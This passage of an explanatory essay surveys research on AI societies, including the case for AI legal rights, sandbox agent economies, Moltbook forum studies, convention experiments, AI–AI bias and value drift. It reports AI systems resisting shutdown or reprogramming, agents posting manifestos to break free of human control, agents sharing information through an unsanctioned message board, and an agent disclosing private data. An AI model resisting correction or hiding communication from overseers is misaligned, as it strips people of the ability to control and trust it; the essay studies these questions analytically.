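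This protection can fail. Settlers in North America enforced property rights among themselves for centuries while taking land from Native Americans, because the law treated the two groups differently. Human property would therefore be safest if machines couldn't easily tell it apart from their own, for example because people and AI systems owned shares in the same companies.

Shared ownership would also let people benefit from the machines' growth. If people in the example above owned 1 per cent of the machine economy from the start, their stake after ten years would be worth 10.24, more than seven times their own economy of 1.34. But a human society that depended on income from that stake would hardly be separate in trade.

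In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that the law should give AI systems a stake in peace. They discuss AI systems that are at least as capable as people and pursue goals people don't want. Under present law, such a system belongs to a company. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40 per cent, the company would rather replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. The system can't achieve its goals if the company shuts it down or reprograms it, so it has a reason to resist. Its resistance gives people a reason to act faster and more forcefully.

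Salib and Goldstein describe this as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both cooperated than if both attacked. The payoffs in the table are made up. The first number in each pair is the people's payoff, and the second is the AI systems'.

| | AI systems keep the peace | AI systems attack |
|---|---|---|
| People keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
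| People attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI systems keep the peace, people get 3 by keeping it too and 5 by attacking. If the AI systems attack, people get 0 by keeping the peace and 1 by attacking. Attacking is better for people either way, and the same is true for the AI systems. Both sides therefore attack and get 1 each, though each would get 3 if both kept the peace.

Threatening AI systems with punishment doesn't help much, because a system that already expects people to shut it down has little more to fear. A legal right not to be shut down doesn't solve the problem either. People couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI systems grew more powerful, and AI systems would gain from it only at humans' expense. The two sides could sign a treaty not to destroy each other, but if one side broke it, the other would no longer exist to enforce it.

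Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AI systems should have the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Corporations, which aren't human either, already have these rights. People might give AI systems computing power in exchange for a cure for a deadly cancer, and billions of smaller deals could follow. Each would be small enough for a court to enforce and would leave both sides better off.

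Suppose continuing trade adds 4 to each side's payoff in the table if both keep the peace. Mutual peace is now worth 7 to each side, while attacking a peaceful partner is still worth 5, so neither side gains by breaking the peace. But a side that expects an attack still does better to attack, because fighting back is worth 1 and staying peaceful is worth 0. Trade therefore makes peace possible, but each side also has to trust the other to keep it.

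The difference in growth rates could undo this. Suppose that as the AI systems' own economy grows, the value to them of trade with people falls from 4 to 1. Peace is then worth 4 to them and attacking is worth 5, so they again have a reason to attack. Salib and Goldstein expect people to have something valuable to sell for longer than many others predict, partly because of comparative advantage. But human work may eventually be worth very little, and a more powerful machine society would also risk less in a war. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that these rights would not solve every problem, and see them as a foundation for imposing legal duties on AI systems.

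In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues suggest another reason to give some AI systems legal status. An AI system might help its users evade taxes while its owner hides behind a company on a Caribbean island. If the system were a legal person, like a corporation, a court could act against it directly. They also argue that human societies hold together by resolving conflicts, not by agreeing on values. If they are right, people and AI systems could live under the same laws without sharing values.

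Law and trade, like political resistance, are therefore more likely to protect people if they begin early and if people acquire property that grows with the machine economy. Law and trade both require continued contact between people and AI systems. On this evidence, the safest form of separation would give the two groups separate territories, and perhaps separate languages, but keep them connected by law and trade.

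### Sandbox economies

People might also keep AI systems partly separate on purpose, to protect themselves from sudden failures. Tomašev and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, use the term *sandbox economy* for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. Such an economy is *intentional* if people design it, or *emergent* if it develops as companies adopt agents. It can also be *permeable* or *impermeable*, depending on how easily it and the human economy affect each other.

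If AI agents traded freely in the human economy, their mistakes could cost people their savings before anyone understood what was happening. Agents can make thousands of decisions before a person can react to one. The danger resembles the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading appears to have caused a sudden collapse in the stock market.

A completely sealed sandbox would be safe but useless, because nothing its agents produced could reach anyone outside. Tomašev and colleagues suggest partial insulation instead, for example by giving agents their own currency and supervising its exchange for ordinary money. Suppose agents hold currency worth $100 million, but the exchange pays out at most $1 million a day. If a fault made every agent sell at once, only $1 million would leave on the first day, and people would have time to step in. The limit wouldn't help much if pension funds had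 bought the agents' currency as an investment, because the funds would lose money when its price fell.

Supervision inside the sandbox would also have to work at machine speed, so machines would usually apply the rules that people set. Tomašev and colleagues propose three levels of supervision. Automated overseers would watch the market and flag suspicious activity. Other automated systems could then freeze accounts and collect evidence, and human experts would decide the hardest cases.

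People could also use a sandbox to distribute resources more fairly. If every user received the same amount of agent currency, each person's assistant could, in principle, bid for shared computing power on equal terms. But equal budgets might not be enough. Tomašev and colleagues cite early studies in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users, so people with the best agents could still get more.

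A sandbox would be hard to maintain even if everyone agreed it was wise. No single company or government controls how permeable the agent economy is, and a company that let its agents trade freely might take customers from one that didn't. Tomašev and colleagues expect a large and probably permeable agent economy to emerge unless people act deliberately to prevent it. A fully permeable one would, in practice, be the ordinary economy with AI agents in it.

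### Why mixed societies may be likelier

Leibo and colleagues think AI-only societies are "rather unlikely" on Earth because human politics and institutions are firmly established. They think such societies are more plausible far from Earth, where AI systems would have more freedom to develop on their own. On Earth, they expect people and AI systems to live together in institutions that grow out of existing ones. Even if AI systems dealt only with each other, people would feel the effects of anything they did that had economic value. For example, people could not easily ignore a labor dispute among the AI systems that ran their country's ports.

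In *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas say they think the next intelligence explosion would come from people and agents working together. They point out that writing and law let institutions keep track of more than any member could, and that language models learned from the record of people's social life. They expect billions of people to work with hundreds of billions of AI agents in shifting combinations that they call *centaurs*. A centaur might be one person directing many agents or one agent serving many people.

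They also think institutions would govern these groups better than correcting each agent separately. A courtroom works because everyone knows what a judge, a lawyer and a jury are supposed to do, whoever fills those roles. Similarly, an AI system at a labor department could check a company's hiring software for discrimination, and another in the courts could check the government's own systems. People would hold some of the roles, so that no group of machines supervised itself.

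AI systems that learned from people could still separate from them, just as emigrants take their language and skills with them and may never come home. Evans and his co-authors also give an example that counts against their optimism: a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand what the whole accounting system did for the economy. People in a mixed society could likewise have little idea where it was going, so mixing would prevent separation without preventing gradual disempowerment.

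People and machines already share some social systems, including financial markets, Wikipedia and Reddit. *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on how well this works. In one experiment, people in a network coordinated their choices sooner when researchers gave central positions to bots that sometimes acted at random, which kept the group from getting stuck. In other studies, people cooperated less and behaved more selfishly when they knew they were dealing with machines.

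Mixing people and machines can also drive people away. Some bidders in online auctions use programs that bid at the last moment. Tsvetkova and colleagues report that first-time bidders who lost to such programs were less likely to take part in another auction. If the same thing happened in many markets, people could end up dealing mainly with one another without having decided to separate. The programs in these studies were much simpler than today's AI agents, so the effect could be stronger or weaker with agents that bargain on people's behalf.

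A mixed society of humans and AI systems seems more likely than separate ones in the near future, mainly because AI systems can't yet maintain the physical infrastructure they depend on. The argument that AI systems would keep using established institutions is weaker over longer periods. Institutions that took centuries to develop might not keep up with an economy that doubled every year, and a machine society that could repair itself would have less reason to use them.

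Some separation could also develop inside a mixed society. Leibo and colleagues describe how AI systems might form their own customs. They would learn norms from people but copy them imperfectly, and the versions that helped them communicate would spread. AI systems might punish one another by cutting off access to data or computing power, and newer models would learn from text that older ones had written. If people had no way to show disapproval, the norms could drift away from human values. Researchers can already look for early signs of such separation by watching how AI agents behave when left to interact with one another.

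## What AI agents do in groups of their own

A group of AI agents would suggest the beginnings of a society if its members shared norms that lasted as members came and went, learned from one another, and did both without people prompting them. Having a large number of agents in one place is not enough. A rule against spam would be such a norm if agents worked it out among themselves, newcomers picked it up, and it lasted after the people who set up the first agents lost interest.

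Moltbook, an online forum where only AI agents are supposed to post, is the largest place to look for these signs. It opened on 28 January 2026, and screenshots of agents discussing their own consciousness and apparently plotting against their owners soon spread widely. TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook* quotes Elon Musk calling it "the very early stages of the singularity".

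Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, a program that starts a language model at regular intervals, shows it the forum and lets it post, comment or vote. Each agent's owner writes the files that describe its character. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), these files set the agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, though some owners leave their agents much more freedom than others.

### An apparent society in nine days

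In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) studied an archive of the forum's first nine days, which held 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments from 27,269 agents. They counted keywords to see what the agents wrote about and mapped which agents replied to which.

Judging by keyword counts, the agents seemed to have a busy society, with words about governance appearing 99,952 times and words about the economy 99,379 times. Agents also opened 50 forums on religion. The best known was for "Crustafarianism", which had a lobster god, five tenets and a doctrine about preserving memories in backup files, but the forum had only 51 subscribers. Despite the alarming screenshots, posts friendly to humans outnumbered hostile ones by 21 to 1.

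Counting words can't show that an institution exists, because an agent that writes "we need a constitution" adds to the governance count even if no agent ever follows a rule. The pattern of replies looks much less like a society than the word counts do. Of 148,273 pairs of agents in which at least one had replied to the other, only 4.1 per cent had replied to each other. About 89 per cent of comments answered the original post instead of another comment, and no conversation went more than four replies deep, whereas discussions on Reddit often go beyond ten. Almost half of the forums went inactive within an hour of their creation.

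*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found more resemblance to human communities in a larger data set of over 4 million posts. For example, a few posts got most of the attention, and interest in a post faded over time much as it does among humans. These results are compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues, because popular posts become still more popular if a website shows them first, even if its readers never talk to each other.

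### Who started the viral episodes

Zhang and colleagues noticed that activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe, which suggests that people were often at the controls. Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to identify those cases from the timing of posts. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at fairly even intervals, while a person who prompts it will do so at odd moments. Li measured this with the *coefficient of variation*:

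CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

An account that posts exactly every four hours scores 0, and one with gaps of 1, 1 and 10 hours between posts scores about 1.06. Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and scores above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent scored below 0.5, 54.8 per cent scored above 1 and the rest fell in between.

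He then found the first post on each of six viral themes. He also compared how common each theme was before and after a security breach took the site offline for 44 hours and forced every agent to log in again.

| Theme | First author's timing | Share of posts before and after the shutdown | Li's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI consciousness | Irregular | 10.2% → 4.0% | Human origin |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 0.51% → 0.18% | Human origin |
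| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | Fell by a factor of 2.5 | Human origin |
| Hostility to humans | Mixed | 0.43% → 0.06% | Human origin |
| Agents writing about "my human" | Unclassified | 17.2% → 4.4% | Suggested by the site's own instructions |
| Secret languages | Unclassified | 0.75% → 0.48% | Unclear |

None of the six themes began with a clearly autonomous agent. But the timing test is less reliable than it appears from the percentages, because an autonomous agent can also post irregularly. If an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability p each time, its CoV is √(1 − p), so an agent that posts on a quarter of its visits scores 0.87 without any human help. Li's method would put this agent in the uncertain group, so it probably undercounts autonomous agents. The test can also err the other way, because a person can write a script that posts on a perfect schedule.

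The shutdown is weaker evidence for the method than Li believes. He concludes that human-operated agents returned first, because 87.7 per cent of the accounts posting in the first six hours afterwards had irregular timing, but elsewhere he writes that agents on a schedule came back before the human operators. The shutdown also affects the scores. An agent with nine gaps of 4 hours and one of 44 hours has a CoV of 1.5, so a perfectly punctual agent would seem human-operated unless the analysis left out the shutdown. A theme's decline also does not show that people were behind it, since the phrase "my human", which the site suggested, declined more than Crustafarianism did.

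Li had no accounts that he knew to be human-prompted or autonomous, so he could not check his classification directly. A version of the paper finished five days earlier classed 26.5 per cent of accounts as autonomous and 36.8 per cent as human-influenced. It also reported that signs of human involvement in the posts' content agreed with the timing. The later version, which used more data and a changed method, found no significant link between the two.

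The best evidence of human influence comes from the security breach. Researchers at the company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed to have. Journalists at 404 Media found that the flaw behind the breach let people post as any agent. Li also found that four accounts had written 32 per cent of the comments he first collected, nearly all on 5 February, often within seconds of one another.

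Three of those four accounts also wrote some of the highest-scoring posts in Zhang and colleagues' data, including manifestos urging agents to break free of human control. The high scores may show very little about what agents prefer, though Zhang and colleagues took them as evidence that such messages appeal to agents. The top post scored 730,718, about 27 times the number of agents in the study, and another post on the site contained working code for exploiting a flaw in the voting system.

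### Whether the agents learned from one another

Even if people started all these themes, the agents could still have changed by taking part, just as children learn from games that adults organize. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested this in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* with 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments from the site's launch to 8 February. They used a small language model to turn each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings have similar lists.

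They first tested whether agents learn from votes. They took ten consecutive posts by one agent, picked the three with the most votes and the three with the fewest, and checked whether the agent's next ten posts moved toward the popular ones and away from the unpopular ones. For comparison, they shuffled the votes at random and repeated the calculation. The real votes predicted the agents' later posts no better than the shuffled ones.

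They also tested whether an agent's posts became more like another agent's post after it commented on that post. They compared the agent's 20 posts before the comment with its 20 posts after it. On average, the later posts were no more similar, and the results were much the same for posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on.

Li and colleagues tested whether the agents shared any knowledge of their community by publishing 45 posts that asked for the most influential users or the most notable posts. Only 15 got any comments, and only one got recommendations of real accounts or posts. The most influential agents also changed from day to day, so no lasting leaders emerged.

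This is good evidence that most agents on Moltbook did not learn much from one another in those twelve days, but weaker evidence of what agents can do. An agent can remember a popular post only if its software saves the result and later shows it to the model. Many owners may not have set this up, and the instructions in an agent's files may have outweighed anything it read on the forum. A few agents could also have learned without noticeably changing the averages.

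Studies over longer periods have not found much more learning. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026) covers 179,062 agents over 100 days and attributes each forum's distinctive language to the kind of agents it attracts. On this explanation, a poetry forum sounds poetic because poetic agents join it, not because it changes them. *Governance by Design* (2026) cites a study in which agents on Moltbook succeeded at 6.7 per cent of cooperative tasks, and proposes its own threshold for meaningful coordination, a success rate above 25 per cent.

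Variety on the site also seems to depend on people. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) examined 13.5 million posts and comments from nearly five months and found that the agents' writing tended to converge in meaning. Li and colleagues, who used different measures and covered only the first twelve days, had found no such trend. The agents that stayed most distinct tended to have owners who gave them material from their own unusual experiences and interests. This resembles the way fresh human data protects models from collapse during training, although here the models' weights stay the same.

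### What became of Moltbook

Meta confirmed on 10 March 2026 that it had bought Moltbook, and the site's two founders joined the company's AI laboratory. By October the site claimed 2.92 million registered agents, but only 214,000 of them had a verified human owner. These figures come from *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), an investigation by the Brazilian magazine Exame that sampled 24,538 posts made between the site's launch and 1 October.

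A few accounts now dominate the site. In the early sample, the ten most active accounts wrote 6 per cent of the posts. Between June and September, the top ten wrote 52 per cent, and one account averaged 410 posts a day. Posts mentioning Crustafarianism fell from 16.7 to 0.7 per cent of the sample, while posts about building and running agents rose from 15.7 to 27.6 per cent. The early figure for Crustafarianism is more than thirty times Ning Li's, probably because the two analyses used different samples and keywords. The direction of the change is therefore more reliable than its size.

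The religion was Moltbook's most famous norm, but it barely outlasted the publicity. The technical posts could be more useful to other agents. If an agent reads that tool permissions should expire and then checks for this in its own work, it has learned from the forum. Exame counted the topics of posts but did not test whether reading the posts changed any agent's behavior.

### Conventions in controlled experiments

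Agents can reach agreement when researchers give them a reason to. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli showed this in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), using a *naming game*. A program repeatedly paired agents at random from a group of 24 to 200. Each agent chose a name from a list without seeing its partner's choice, and both scored points if the names matched and lost points if they did not. The agents could see only their own recent rounds, and nobody told them that they belonged to a larger group.

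If there are ten names and everyone chooses at random, a pair matches one time in ten. But when two agents match, both have a reason to use that name again, which makes it more likely to match in later rounds. One name eventually spread through the whole group, although no agent was in charge or could see the whole group.

The groups also developed biases that their members had not shown individually. Even when agents with no history chose two names equally often, groups of them settled on one name more often than the other. This can happen if agents are more likely to keep using one of the names after a failed match. If they kept name A after 60 per cent of failed matches but name B after only 50 per cent, their first choices would show no bias, but groups would usually settle on A. Testing a single agent before releasing it might therefore miss a bias that appears only in groups. A small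 group of agents that always used a different name could also overturn an established convention if the group was large enough.

In the naming game, the software shows each agent the results of its earlier rounds, and the scoring rewards agreement. Many agents on Moltbook may have lacked both features, so learning from others may depend more on memory and incentives than on the number of agents. The experiment meets the first two conditions for the beginnings of a society, though in a very simple form, because the agents learned from one another and their convention held. It doesn't meet the third, because researchers designed the game and told the agents to maximize their points. Agreeing on a name is also much easier than agreeing on a rule that burdens some members more than others.

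Agents with their own task may find other ways to communicate. In August 2026, METR reported that agents being tested at OpenAI had shared information with one another through an unsanctioned message board.

### Models' preference for model-written text

AI systems could also favor one another without forming a group. In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito and colleagues tested for this by asking language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to choose between two products, two scientific papers or two films. A person had written one option's description, and a language model had written the other's. The researchers presented each pair in both orders because models tend to favor whichever option comes first.

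The models tended to choose the option that a model had described. The model's descriptions may simply have been better, so a small group of people were given the same kinds of choices. They preferred the model-written descriptions less strongly overall, which suggests that quality does not fully explain the models' choices.

Even a modest preference for model-written work could marginalize people if AI systems made enough of the decisions. Suppose two applicants for a grant are equally good, but only one had a model write the application. At each stage, an AI system compares the two and favors the model-written one 60 per cent of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If the funder multiplies the odds from three independent comparisons, they rise to about 3.4 to 1, and the applicant who used a model wins 77 per cent of the time. Suppliers, journalists and job seekers could face the same disadvantage.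 People who could not afford a good model, or did not want to use one, would gradually lose business to people who used one.

However, the experiment tested the effect of who wrote the text, not who would benefit from the choice. A human baker whose advertisement was written by a model would gain from the bias, while an AI seller that used a human copywriter would lose. The bias could therefore push people to rely more on AI, which would tie the two groups together instead of separating them. The experiment also doesn't show that models recognize text by other models or choose it to help them, since they may just favor a familiar style. The models tested are now old, and newer ones or clearer instructions about what to look for might reduce the bias. Companies could test for it by having people and models describe the same product, as Laurito and colleagues did.

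### Whether human values fade in closed groups

A group of agents that trained on its own output might gradually lose the values people had given it. *Got a Secret?* (2026) cites theoretical work which concludes that this loss is mathematically inevitable in isolated groups. The loss is measured using *mutual information*, which here means how much one could learn about human standards of safety by observing the agents.

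The data-processing inequality, which also limits what a closed training loop can learn about the outside world, explains why such information cannot grow. Let V stand for the values people gave the first model, M₁ for that model, and M₂, M₃ and so on for successors that each learn only from the one before. Then

I(V; M₁) ≥ I(V; M₂) ≥ I(V; M₃) ≥ …

where I is mutual information. If the second model loses the rule against revealing medical records, the third can't recover it from the second.

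Suppose the first model follows a set of yes-or-no rules, and each successor has a 2 per cent chance of reversing any given rule. After ten generations, about 83 per cent of the rules would still match the originals. After fifty, only about 56 per cent would match, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

But the inequality alone doesn't make the loss inevitable, because ≥ allows the information to stay the same. A group that copied its rules perfectly would keep all of them. The values could also survive if the agents kept the original human-written rules in their training data, or if people corrected the models every ten generations, which would keep agreement in the example at 83 per cent or higher. In both cases, the group would no longer be fully isolated.

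Mutual information is also a poor measure of good behavior. A model that reliably did the opposite of what people wanted would contain just as much information about their wishes as one that obeyed. The inequality therefore can't guarantee that agents stay safe even if they lose no information, and some of the information they do lose might not matter.

Moltbook can't show whether values fade in this way in a closed group of agents that train themselves, because people set up its agents and continue to influence them, and posting doesn't change the agents' weights. Its posts could still affect later models trained on them. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) compiles 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments from the site's first twelve days for research on such training.

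Agents can also abandon a rule without any training. *Got a Secret?* describes a simulation in which agents had private information about people and could read one another's posts. In an extreme case, an agent that had seen posts treating the disclosure of such information as normal revealed sensitive details in 27 of its 29 messages. *Got a Secret?* argues that agents can follow a group's norms without internalizing them, because seeing the norms in context is enough. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that interacting with other agents had no lasting effect on what agents posted. An agent might return to its usual behavior once the posts were no longer in its input, but by then the private information would already be public.
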